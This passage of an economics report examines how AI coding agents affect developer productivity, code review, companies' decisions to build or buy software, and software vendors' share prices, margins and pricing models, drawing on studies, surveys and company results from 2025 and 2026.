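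These explanations have different consequences for prices, but the data are not enough to tell them apart. If quality is the problem, skilled testers and designers become more valuable, at least until AI can do their work. If people have trouble finding the apps, whoever controls access to users gains, and better coding agents would only make the competition for attention worse. Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to build an audience, so some of the missing use may come later.

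### Why other studies find smaller gains

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate a much smaller effect on output. They examined more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and concluded that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. This raised developers' quarterly online code contributions by only 3.6%.

In their 2025 preprint, Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier to detect AI-written code from the code itself. They started with functions people wrote before capable AI tools existed. One AI model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They trained the classifier on the resulting pairs, then compared each developer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. As a check, they confirmed that the classifier's false alarms from before AI tools existed did not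 predict output.

The 3.6% gain is a tenth of the 36% that Demirer and colleagues find for autocomplete, partly because the studies measure different things. Daniotti and colleagues estimate the effect of AI at its average level of use, which includes people who barely use it, and classifier errors probably lower their estimate. Demirer and colleagues study people who chose to adopt a tool, and their method gives the least active developers a lot of influence. The preprint's data also end in 2024, before coding agents arrived. Still, if AI wrote 29% of functions and output rose by only 3.6%, most of that code probably replaced code people would have written anyway.

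In the study by Daniotti and colleagues, newcomers to GitHub used AI for a larger share of their code, but only experienced developers gained measurably. That would make sense if judging code is the scarce skill. Demirer and colleagues find the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, but someone who rarely posts code in public may still have years of experience.

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

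That result applies to an earlier generation of tools. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both margins of error include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

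These figures probably understate the gains, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the data too unreliable to say by how much.

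Time saved on a task can also exaggerate the value of AI. In a separate analysis of Claude Code transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its own technical staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the tool. METR treats this as an upper limit on their productivity gain. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. The time saving is large, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may be worth little.

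Studies inside companies find larger effects than the early trials. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy and light Copilot use, adjusting for time spent coding. Engineers completed roughly 40% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). However, a completed pull request is several steps short of a product that customers use.

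### Can agents take over review?

The limit on output in the weak-link model depends on people having to check what AI produces. If an agent halves the time a reviewer needs for each change, the reviewer can approve twice as many, and if no human check is needed, review is no longer a bottleneck. Agents can already read a proposed change, run tests on it and suggest corrections, so companies have to decide how much human review they can safely give up.

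Researchers studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their spending on AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, because it occurred across all developers at the same time.

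The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the checking.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

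Human reviewers also looked less closely. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through with only automatic approval.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. But these measures would miss undiscovered security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain a year later. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit because it had many new projects. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in those projects, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

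Other companies have had more trouble. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* summarises a mid-2025 study of more than 10,000 developers by the software analytics firm Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. Their overall measures of software delivery did not improve. Faros AI collected these figures before agents improved sharply in late 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models review code.

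The evidence so far suggests that agents can take over much routine review, at least where mistakes are easy to reverse. Companies have more reason to keep people involved when a fault could expose customers' data or stop payments. Some of the work before and after review is also hard to automate, such as deciding what customers need and persuading them to try the product. Even if an agent checked its code perfectly, an unknown app would still have to compete for attention with 100,000 others released that month.

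Automation also replaces some scarce human time with computing power. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. By the end, that was roughly $19 per pull request, up from less than $2. These figures exclude other AI tools and the time people still spend reviewing the code. For a company that pays its engineers by the hour, $19 is a small price if it saves even half an hour of careful review.

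## When customers build software instead of buying it

A program that a company writes for its own staff does not have to compete for attention in an app store. If coding agents make such programs cheap enough, customers can build what they need instead of paying software vendors. Malo and colleagues set out the costs a customer would have to compare and gathered public evidence up to October 2026 on whether customers are switching. They found that customers were building far more software than before, but they found no clear fall in how much customers bought.

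### What each option costs

The comparison covers one workflow, such as recording and trimming screen clips, rather than a whole commercial product. A department that only crops photographs and removes backgrounds can do without most of Photoshop. If monthly costs stay constant for T months, the customer compares these two sums:

Cost of buying = p × T + I + A + S

Cost of building = B + V + M + (h + m) × T + λF

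For the buyer, p is the monthly subscription bill, I is the cost of integrating the product with other systems, A is administration, and S is lock-in, the cost of depending on a vendor that is hard to leave. For the builder, B is the cost of drafting the program, including tokens, and V is the cost of verifying that it works. M is migration from the old product, h is hosting, and m is maintenance. λF is the expected cost of failures. For example, a 10% chance of a $30,000 fault adds $3,000.

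Building software makes sense if it costs less than buying it, after adjusting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. Malo and colleagues call the set of workflows that pass this test the software substitution frontier.

A hypothetical team of forty pays $15 per person per month for a project-tracking tool. Over the team's three-year planning period, buying would cost $24,600, made up of $21,600 in subscription fees and $3,000 in other costs. Building a replacement would cost $21,900.

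| Cost of building | Over 36 months | Do agents lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | $3,500 | Yes, by a lot |
| Verification | $4,800 | Partly: they run tests and review routine changes, but people still decide what the tool should do |
| Migration | $1,600 | Little direct evidence |
| Hosting and maintenance | $9,000 | Partly: they fix routine faults, but the hosting bill remains |
| Expected failures | $3,000 | Unknown |

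There is strong evidence that AI models can draft software. Malo and colleagues cite the steep fall in the cost of the Aider coding benchmark, as well as results from Vibe Code Bench, in which models build web applications from short descriptions. Nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% on Vibe Code Bench's tests of whether the applications' functions worked. Those scores are averages, so an application could pass most of its tests and still fail at a task a team does every day. The benchmark also gives models a prepared environment and does not test security or maintenance.

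Agents remain much less dependable on long tasks than their best results suggest. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. For the highest-scoring model in its series, released in April 2026, the estimate was 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate but 3.1 hours at 80%. The first figure is slightly beyond the range METR considers reliable, and newer models are stronger. But a company that relies on a tool every day needs it to work far more than 80% of the time, so somebody has to find and fix the remaining faults.

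Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that agents cut development costs substantially and running costs moderately, though model bills, oversight and extra checking offset some of the saving. By a common rule of thumb from before AI, 60% to 80% of a business program's lifetime cost comes after initial development. Klotz's argument is theoretical, and agents may yet take over more of the upkeep, but some evidence suggests they can also add to it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study cited by Malo and colleagues, found that open-source projects using Cursor gained speed at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

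### Why the number of seats matters

With only ten users, the same subscription and other buying costs come to $8,400 over three years. Building would cost $18,400 even if the draft were free, so the smaller team should keep buying. The builder pays for verification, hosting and repairs no matter how few people use the tool, while a vendor spreads these costs over all its customers.

At $15 a seat, building breaks even at 35 seats. If hired programmers had charged $60,000 for the draft, the break-even point would have been 140 seats. Making drafts even cheaper would now help little in this example, since a free draft would lower the break-even point only to 29 seats. Halving the costs of verification, hosting and maintenance would lower it to 23.

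The team of forty can also benefit without building anything. Buying and building cost the same at about $13 a seat, so the team has good reason to refuse to pay more. If it would pay an extra $3,000 over three years to have a vendor to call instead of being responsible for the tool itself, that limit rises to just over $15 a seat, and the current subscription is worth keeping.

Some of the clearest reported cases involve small firms, although this arithmetic seems to suggest that large customers would leave first. In *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, 李 relays a report by The Information that within six months, at least five companies with 20 to 70 employees had ended contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot, which both sell software for keeping track of customers. The companies built their own replacements with AI tools.

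High prices help explain why some customers build their own software. Hank AI, a medical software company with 24 full-time employees, had been paying Salesforce $40,000 a year, or about $139 per employee per month. Over three years that comes to $120,000, more than five times the cost of the hypothetical project tracker. Greenleaf Management, a property firm with about 55 employees, had also been paying a full-time employee and an outside consultant to manage its Salesforce account. It says its new applications save about $100,000 a year and cost about $300 a month to maintain.

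Such savings probably leave out some of the builders' time. The Seattle Seawolves, a professional rugby team, cut software spending by about $100,000 after four engineers spent four months building a replacement for Salesforce and a ticketing system. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, their work cost $160,000. The project could still pay off over several years, but only if repairs don't take much more of the engineers' time.

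Larger organisations have more to gain, but the change is more complicated for them. The drug company Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, wants to move 80% of the work now handled by ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing firms to agents and other tools, and to save at least $10 million a year. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, reports considerable resistance within the team. Sanofi will still pay vendors for part of the new system, including Snowflake for data storage.

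Klotz expects building to make most sense for simple utilities and for custom tools that give a firm a competitive advantage. Banks and hospitals have more reason to keep buying systems that must meet legal requirements, because established vendors already have the certificates and audit records. AI companies disclaim responsibility for the code their tools write, so a customer that builds its own system bears the consequences of a serious fault. The customer also needs staff who can recognise such a fault, which many firms lack.

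### How much more people are building

Programmers share reusable bundles of code, called packages, through public registries. Malo and colleagues compared the growth in new packages before ChatGPT's release, between that release and the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and after that preview.

| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
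| PyPI, for the Python language | 26% a year | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io, for the Rust language | 39% a year | 19% | 123% |

The number of Rust packages grew much faster after agents arrived, while growth in Python packages only returned to its earlier pace. The date that best fits the acceleration also varies between registries, and for Python it is August 2024, before the first preview of Claude Code. Agents probably explain part of the growth, but spam and changes in registry rules may also have contributed.

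A GitHub search in September 2026 found 16.46 million public commits that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. The count misses AI-assisted commits that carry no credit, includes some duplicates, and rises when more people start adding a credit line. It shows that agents now write a lot of public code, but it is weak evidence of how many finished tools people have.

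To look for substitutes, Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products and searched for open-source projects that did the same main job. They found 575, which is an upper limit because keyword rules decided some of the matches. Two thirds of these projects were created before February 2025. The share of newer projects was higher for narrow tools. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after that date, as did four of the five alternatives to the PDF service Smallpdf.

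The newer projects may be harder to keep going. In a smaller sample of projects that name the product they aim to replace, those created after agents arrived had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for those created before ChatGPT. The older projects have had years longer to attract contributors, so the gap does not prove the new ones will fail. But a company that adopts a project with four contributors may end up maintaining the code itself.

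### The Craft suite

The Craft suite shows how fast agents can draft large programs. Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, its makers created 12 open-source applications modelled on products such as Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Excel and AutoCAD. After 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits, and at least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. *Crafting Apps*, a page by the suite's makers, ArtCraft, promises layouts and shortcuts that professionals already know. Those would remove the kind of small annoyance that put Spolsky off a free browser.

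In their makers' roadmaps, the AI-built Adobe clones have a median rating of 50% ready for real work. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer had projected roughly complete parity with Adobe's products within a month, then said that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". According to the roadmap for PhotoCraft, the Photoshop counterpart, full parity would take an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agents' work. If that estimate is right and the work can be divided evenly, twenty agents running day and night could finish in under nine days. Running time would then not be the main obstacle, but people would still have to check what the agents produce.

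*ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) concluded that the suite could not yet replace Adobe's products for most professionals. It reported uneven performance, missing features and trouble exchanging files with other programs. But it found the illustration program capable enough for ordinary jobs and the PDF program useful for everyday tasks. Someone who needs only those functions could perhaps cancel an Adobe subscription long before the suite matches Adobe's full range.

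The Craft suite also had help that a private tool would not get. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or suggested features, and 876 proposed changes to the code. A company that builds software for its own forty employees has to find most of the faults itself. The suite is therefore a better guide to the cost of a draft than to the total cost of building.

### What buyers report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at organisations around the world, conducted in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten were at organisations that regularly used AI. Of these, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could make its own version with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies, 19% in insurance and 17% in the public and social sector.

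A company with 200 software subscriptions counts toward the 32% if it skipped buying a single extra feature, even if its software bill kept growing. Some respondents may also have been thinking of products they would never have bought anyway. The answers are good evidence that agents affect some purchases, but we can't tell from them how much money vendors lost or whether the home-made tools worked.

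Developers less often describe their work as a replacement for a vendor's product. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 of the 30,903 respondents described what they built in-house. Malo and colleagues report that 77.3% of these built small scripts and 63% built internal tools for their team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Small scripts usually do jobs for which no vendor was selling a product.

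Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* found that 35% of respondents had replaced a subscription product with software they had built. That figure is almost certainly too high for companies in general, because Retool sells tools for building internal software and drew its 817 respondents from its own customers and other builders. Managers may not know how much building is going on, since 60% of respondents had built something without IT oversight in the past year. Such tools bypass the usual approval process, and the company may not learn what they cost to maintain until the people who built them leave.

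The general preference for building software has hardly changed. In Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026), 56.0% of 830 IT decision-makers said they preferred to build most applications in-house, compared with 56.6% in the second half of 2025. A majority already preferred to build, but agents could change how often companies act on that preference.

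### What buyers spend and install

US national accounts divide investment in software into packaged products, custom software that firms commission from others, and software that they write for themselves.

| Share of US private software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software from outside developers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software built in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

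The middle row is what remains after subtracting the two shares that Malo and colleagues report. As packaged software's share grew, the share of commissioned software fell the most, and the share of software that firms wrote themselves fell less. If customers had been replacing packaged products on a large scale by the end of 2025, the packaged share should have grown more slowly or fallen, unless vendors were raising prices or finding new customers at the same time.

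Installations follow a similar pattern, with one exception. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers, counts installations by users who agree to share the data. Yearly installations of Notion, a commercial note-taking and planning tool, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, while those of AppFlowy, an open-source alternative, reached only 2.4% of Notion's. Installations of Postman, which developers use to test the connections between programs, rose from 63,350 to 139,258 over the same period.

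Postman's open-source rival, Bruno, is the exception. It grew from almost no installations to 75,820, or 54% of Postman's total. This shows that a free alternative can gain many users while the commercial product keeps growing. Some of Bruno's users might otherwise have paid for Postman, but installation counts don't measure subscriptions, and one person may have both programs installed. Bruno is weak evidence for an AI-driven shift because it predates ChatGPT and nobody has shown that agents contributed to its rise.

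### Why the measures disagree

The investment figures could miss a lot of building, because US statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If a company pays ten developers $1.5 million a year and agents enable them to build twice as many tools, the recorded value of their work stays at $1.5 million. If the company instead built the original number of tools with five developers, its recorded in-house investment would halve, even though it had bought no extra software. The in-house share could therefore fall while companies build much more software. The packaged share is more informative, because a cancelled purchase does reduce it.

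Timing also explains some of the gap. The investment series ends in 2025, while McKinsey's respondents answered in mid-2026, after agents had improved sharply. A company may also have a working replacement but still be paying the vendor because it is halfway through a three-year contract.

Customers can also drop a product in ways the public counts don't include. An employee who asks a general AI assistant to rephrase a paragraph may no longer need a subscription to QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool. Malo and colleagues found no new open-source alternatives to QuillBot, as one would expect if people were using chatbots instead, but had no data on how often people do this. Some companies also write private tools that never appear on GitHub.

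Most of the software that companies have newly built for themselves so far probably adds to what they buy rather than replacing it. This would explain why many developers build scripts but few replace vendors, and why packaged software has kept its share. But the evidence is equally consistent with a modest amount of replacement, mostly of narrow tools and overpriced contracts, which would be too small to show up in national totals.

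To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same customers for several years. Before an agent started writing a replacement, they would agree with the customer on what it must do. They would then record the hours people spent checking and repairing it, and the bills for models and hosting. At each subscription renewal, they would check whether staff still used the new tool and whether the company had bought fewer seats. They would also need to compare these customers with similar companies that kept buying software, since firms cut subscriptions for many other reasons. A cheaper but less conclusive test, which Malo and colleagues propose for 2028, is to see whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing vendors has risen above 18.6%.

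Researchers would need to see contract prices as well as cancellations. If the team of forty negotiates its subscription down from $15 to about $13 a seat by threatening to build its own software, the vendor loses about $2,700 over three years, even though the team cancels nothing and writes no code.

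## What software companies can charge

Most business software contracts are private, so outsiders rarely learn what discounts customers win by threatening to leave. In 2026, public share prices and quarterly results became the main evidence in the argument over whether software companies were losing pricing power. Much of the argument concerns software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet and usually pay for by the seat, meaning per user.

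### The fall and recovery of software shares

The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April, an episode people in the market called the "SaaSpocalypse". The Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that companies would use AI to build applications in-house more cheaply. The selling sped up after Anthropic released tools that made complex legal, sales and marketing tasks easier, according to the Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026).

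The index began to recover in late June. On October 6 it reached its highest level since November 2025, up 5% for the year. By late November it had slipped slightly below where it began the year, in a technology sell-off that hit chip makers harder.

Results for individual companies in the index varied widely. By late November, shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against cyberattacks, had risen 72% and 89% since the start of the year. Salesforce and Adobe had each fallen more than 30%, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had fallen 58%.

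The S&P index also gives large companies more weight. 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026) gives figures for an index that weights 153 business software companies equally. This index fell 23.8% by April 10, then rose 25% from that low by November 10, which left it about 5% below its starting point.

### What a share price can show

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall a long way before a company cuts what it charges customers. Suppose a software company will pay its owners $5 a share next year, and investors expect that payment to grow by 5% a year indefinitely. If they want a 10% annual return, the share is worth $5 divided by the difference between 10% and 5%, or $100. If they lower their growth forecast to 3.25%, the share's value falls by 26%, to $74, even if the company has not lost any customers.

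The recovery in share prices also came mainly from changes in investors' outlook. 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) summarises a broker's study of 49 software companies between late June and early October. The median share price rose 45%. Expected earnings per share rose only 8%, while the price investors paid for each dollar of expected earnings rose 32%.

Jose attributes more of the rebound to earnings. Analysts' forecast for the sector's profit growth in 2026 rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in October. But that raises expected 2026 profits by only about 6%, close to the broker's figure. Profits held up better than analysts had feared, but most of the rebound came from investors becoming less worried about later years.

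Researchers can better estimate the effect of a single announcement with an event study, which compares a share's movement in the days around the event with what they would expect given the wider market. If software shares fell 8% after an AI release while the market's decline implied a fall of 1%, they would attribute up to seven percentage points to the release. They would still be measuring expected profits, which can fall without any change in a vendor's prices if it sells fewer seats, pays more for AI models or spends more on winning customers.

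The investors who sold in early 2026 may also have been right but too early. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat to established vendors.

### Three companies' results

Three software companies betting on AI reported results on December 2, 2026. In after-hours trading, Snowflake's shares rose more than 10% at one point, while Salesforce's fell more than 10% and C3.ai's fell about 18%.

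| | Snowflake | Salesforce | C3.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main product** | Storage and analysis of company data | Customer records and tools for sales and support | A tool that builds business applications from a plain description |
| **How it charges** | By the computing and storage customers use | Mostly subscriptions, with some charges for what agents do | Mostly subscriptions, now changing |
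| **Quarterly revenue** | $1.74 billion, up 43% | $11.63 billion, up 13% | $53.2 million, down about 29% |
| **Outlook** | Raised its full-year forecast for product revenue | Forecast less for the next quarter than analysts expected | Withdrew its full-year forecast |

Snowflake earns more when its customers process more data, whether people or agents do the work. Its existing customers spent 29% more than a year earlier. According to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a record of the company's call with analysts, 32% of its users now use CoCo, its coding agent. People who came to Snowflake only for CoWork, its office assistant, accounted for 21% of the growth in users, up from 5% a quarter earlier.

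刘 (2026), in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, notes that Salesforce's revenue grew only about 9% without the $470 million from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Its operating cash flow fell 29%. Still, a general collapse in Salesforce's prices seems unlikely, because the company would have had to sell far more to grow 9% despite it.

C3.ai has stopped selling its older platform and applications separately. Its new main product, C3 Code, builds, tests and deploys applications, which puts the company in direct competition with general coding agents. Subscription revenue, which makes up 95% of the total, fell 27.8%, according to Reuters' *C3.ai withdraws full-year forecast as it shifts to new C3 Code business* (2026). The company is changing both its product and its business model, so the fall in revenue is weak evidence about how much AI has reduced demand for its older applications.

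The Information's *Why Snowflake Is Winning the AI Trade and Salesforce Isn’t* attributes the difference between Snowflake and Salesforce to the business models they started with. That is plausible, but the two companies also sell different products. Agents need well-organised company data, so cheaper AI would probably raise demand for Snowflake's service even if it charged by the seat. Microsoft's shares also recovered from the sell-off, although it sells much of its office software by the seat.

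### Why agents undermine seat pricing

Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer customers' questions and pays $100 a month for each to use a support program, or $10,000 a month in total. It then introduces an AI agent that resolves 4,000 of the 10,000 questions it gets each month. Sixty people can answer the rest, so the monthly software bill falls to $6,000 even though the company handles as many questions as before.

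To recover the lost $4,000, the vendor could raise the price of a seat to about $167. The customer would probably resist, since the remaining employees get no more from the program than before. The vendor could instead supply the agent and charge $1 for every question it resolves, which would bring the bill back to $10,000.

The customer might be willing to pay much more than $1. If an employee costs $4,000 a month and answers 100 questions a month, each question the agent resolves saves $40 in wages. But the vendor can charge close to $40 only if no other vendor offers a comparable agent. If several did, competition would push the price towards the cost of running one.

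It is not yet clear how many seats vendors are losing. 钛媒体 cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 88% of respondents had not reduced how often they used their customer-records software over the past year. This suggests people still open such programs when they have AI assistants. It is weaker evidence about seats, because a team that shrinks from 100 people to 60 can still use a program just as often per person.

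In July 2026, the research firm Gartner projected that AI agents could disrupt up to $234 billion of spending on business applications by 2030, or about 20% of what companies will then spend on applications sold as a service (SaaS). George Brocklehurst of Gartner argues that agents are breaking the link between growth in users and growth in software revenue. He expects SaaS to survive in a different form.

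The $234 billion is an upper limit on the spending exposed, and vendors would not necessarily lose it. If a customer cancels 40 seats but pays the same vendor for an agent, the vendor keeps the revenue. Gartner also expects the market for business applications to grow from $384.8 billion in 2024 to $812.6 billion in 2030. If vendors lost the whole $234 billion, the market would still be about 50% bigger than in 2024, with growth of roughly 7% a year instead of 13%. The comparison is rough because the two estimates evidently define the market differently. The $234 billion is 29% of $812.6 billion, not 20%.

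### Charging for work instead of users

Vendors have started to change what they charge for. 钛媒体 reports that the think tank 智讯智库 examined 186 business software groups and found clear evidence of how 61 of them charge for AI.

| Method | Vendors | What the support company would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 22 | Seats for its staff, plus a charge for the agent's work |
| Usage or credits | 20 | Every question the agent attempts |
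| Subscription or package | 13 | A fixed monthly fee, however much the agent does |
| Outcome or revenue share | 6 | Only the questions the agent resolves |

These counts cover AI features, and many of the same vendors still sell their older products per seat. The 61 may also differ from the 125 whose methods were unclear.

A fixed fee is risky for the vendor because some customers use AI far more than others. If each run of an agent costs the vendor 10 cents and customers pay $100 a month, a customer who runs it 50 times that month costs the vendor $5, while one who runs it 2,000 times costs $200. Charging by use removes that risk, but the customer can't be sure what next month's bill will be.

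Charging by outcome makes the vendor pay for failures. If each attempt costs the vendor 40 cents and the support agent resolves 4,000 of 5,000 questions, the vendor spends $2,000, or 50 cents for each question it can bill. The vendor and the buyer also have to agree on what counts as resolved, because a chat that a customer gives up on and closes might be recorded as a success.

According to 刘, Boston Consulting Group concludes that charging for a mix of seats and usage may work better than charging only for outcomes in most high-value AI applications. Software professionals told 刘 that seat pricing still makes sense where results are hard to measure and customers are willing to pay for features.

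The change makes it harder to tell whether software is getting cheaper. In the support example, a seat still costs $100, and the customer's total bill, including the vendor's agent, is still $10,000, or an average of $1 per question. If competition later halved the price of the agent's work, a price index that tracked only seats would not show the fall. An index of the cost per question would show it, but would need adjusting for the quality of the answers.

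### The cost of running AI features

A software vendor pays a model charge each time an AI feature runs, which lowers its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service).

Suppose each seat costs the support vendor $15 a month to serve. With 100 seats, it keeps $8,500 of its $10,000, a gross margin of 85%. After adding the agent, it still takes in $10,000 but spends $900 on 60 seats and $2,000 on the agent's 5,000 attempts. It keeps $7,100, and its margin drops to 71%.

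Snowflake's adjusted gross margin on product revenue has also fallen, from 76% a year ago to 72.6% in the latest quarter. The adjustment leaves out some costs, such as staff pay in shares. Product revenue grew by 45%, from $1,158.4 million to $1,682 million, while adjusted gross profit grew by about 39%, from $879.2 million to about $1,221 million. Each additional dollar of product revenue brought in about 65 cents of gross profit, compared with an average of 76 cents a year earlier.

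Snowflake's managers blame the lower margins on AI work. They do not disclose the margin on that work, but if it were 50% and the margin on everything else were still 76%, AI would account for about 13% of product revenue. They also seem to have underestimated the effect. In May, Snowflake forecast a product gross margin of 75% for the full year. It later cut the forecast to 74%, and in December to 73.5%, because customers had used its AI products more than it expected.

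The company says it is putting adoption ahead of margins for now. It plans to negotiate lower prices with AI labs and cloud companies, run open-weight models on its own chips and use AI to make its systems more efficient. 金融界 also reports that it has slowed hiring, adding a net 353 employees so far this financial year, compared with about 1,200 in the same period a year earlier. Partly for that reason, its adjusted operating margin, which also accounts for sales, research and administrative costs, rose by 5.8 percentage points to 17%. A vendor can therefore become more profitable even if its gross margin falls.

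Salesforce expects to pay Anthropic about $300 million for tokens in 2026. That is about 0.6% of Salesforce's revenue at the latest quarter's pace, but about a fifth of the $1.5 billion a year that Agentforce, its AI agent platform, was bringing in by August. Agentforce accounts for only part of the bill, because Salesforce also uses Anthropic's models in other products, such as its messaging program Slack.

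BCG considers gross margins of 50% to 60% acceptable for a new AI product, and thinks some applications that depend on frontier models may never reach the 80% to 90% that software companies are used to. Falling token prices would help, but vendors would keep the savings only where competition is weak. The head of one software company told 刘 that even a vendor with a valuable AI product has to keep cutting its running costs, because cheaper models and new competitors push down what it can charge.

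### What customers still pay for

Investors who expect software prices to fall argue that customers can now build most of what vendors sell. 虎嗅's *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026) accepts this for products that only move a manual process onto a web page with a few forms and approval buttons. It predicts the most price pressure on products with no unique data and no deep role in the customer's work. If a product's features are easy to copy, customers' ability to build their own version limits what the vendor can charge, even if few of them do so.

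Vendors counter that companies pay for much more than features. They also pay for controls over who may see which records, connections to other systems, legal compliance and a supplier that takes responsibility when something fails. A BetterCloud survey cited by 钛媒体 offers some support for this. In it, 84% of IT departments were testing or using autonomous agents, compared with 17% of finance and procurement departments and 10% of legal departments. Companies seem slower to hand over work where a mistake could cost money or break a contract.

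Budgets don't suggest a mass departure from software vendors either. In March 2026, the investment bank Jefferies asked chief information officers what they would cut heavily to make room for AI. The most common answer was IT services and systems integration, at 71%. Only 12% named back-office applications, and none named security software. This fits the US investment figures, in which custom software from outside developers lost the most share. Menlo Ventures, which invests in AI companies, found in September that 22% of new AI spending came out of existing software budgets, with 13 percentage points going to AI upgrades from the same vendor and nine to new AI companies.

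Some established vendors are losing customers to other vendors rather than to software the customers build themselves, though the loss to them is the same either way. Flix, the owner of FlixBus, replaced a set of SaaS tools with Snowflake's CoWork. Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, says customers pay for CoWork mainly with money from reporting and analysis tools they have cancelled. New companies are growing quickly too. Annual revenue at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, rose from $200 million to more than $400 million between May and October 2026.

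Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, argues that AI will give Salesforce more pricing power. On this view, AI models are becoming the commodity, and an agent's usefulness is limited by the customer records it can draw on. Henriques quotes Wells Fargo analysts: "lower cost of intelligence increases value of incumbent data." Salesforce would then be like the copper firm that could charge more once zinc became free.

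Unlike the copper firm, which owned its copper, Salesforce mostly stores records about its customers' own business. More valuable records help Salesforce raise prices only if customers would find them hard to move, and AI is making them easier to move. Snowflake's customers used its AI tool in 55% of their migrations to its platform last quarter, up from 43% the quarter before, and Cisco finished moving its data a year ahead of schedule.

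钛媒体 reports that the large systems that run a company's orders, stock and accounts take six to nine months to design and build, and that AI agents could cut this to two or three. That would help a vendor such as SAP persuade customers to move from their old systems to its cloud service. It would also make it cheaper for those customers to leave SAP for a rival, giving them a stronger position when they negotiate a renewal.

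## Books, images and freelance work

The markets for books, pictures and music have filled with new products, much as the app stores have, but the effects on prices and existing producers vary a lot from one market to another. AI might be expected to commoditise these products faster than software because their buyers can switch more easily. A reader can try another novelist without having to move years of records, as a company leaving SAP must.

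### When buyers cannot tell the difference

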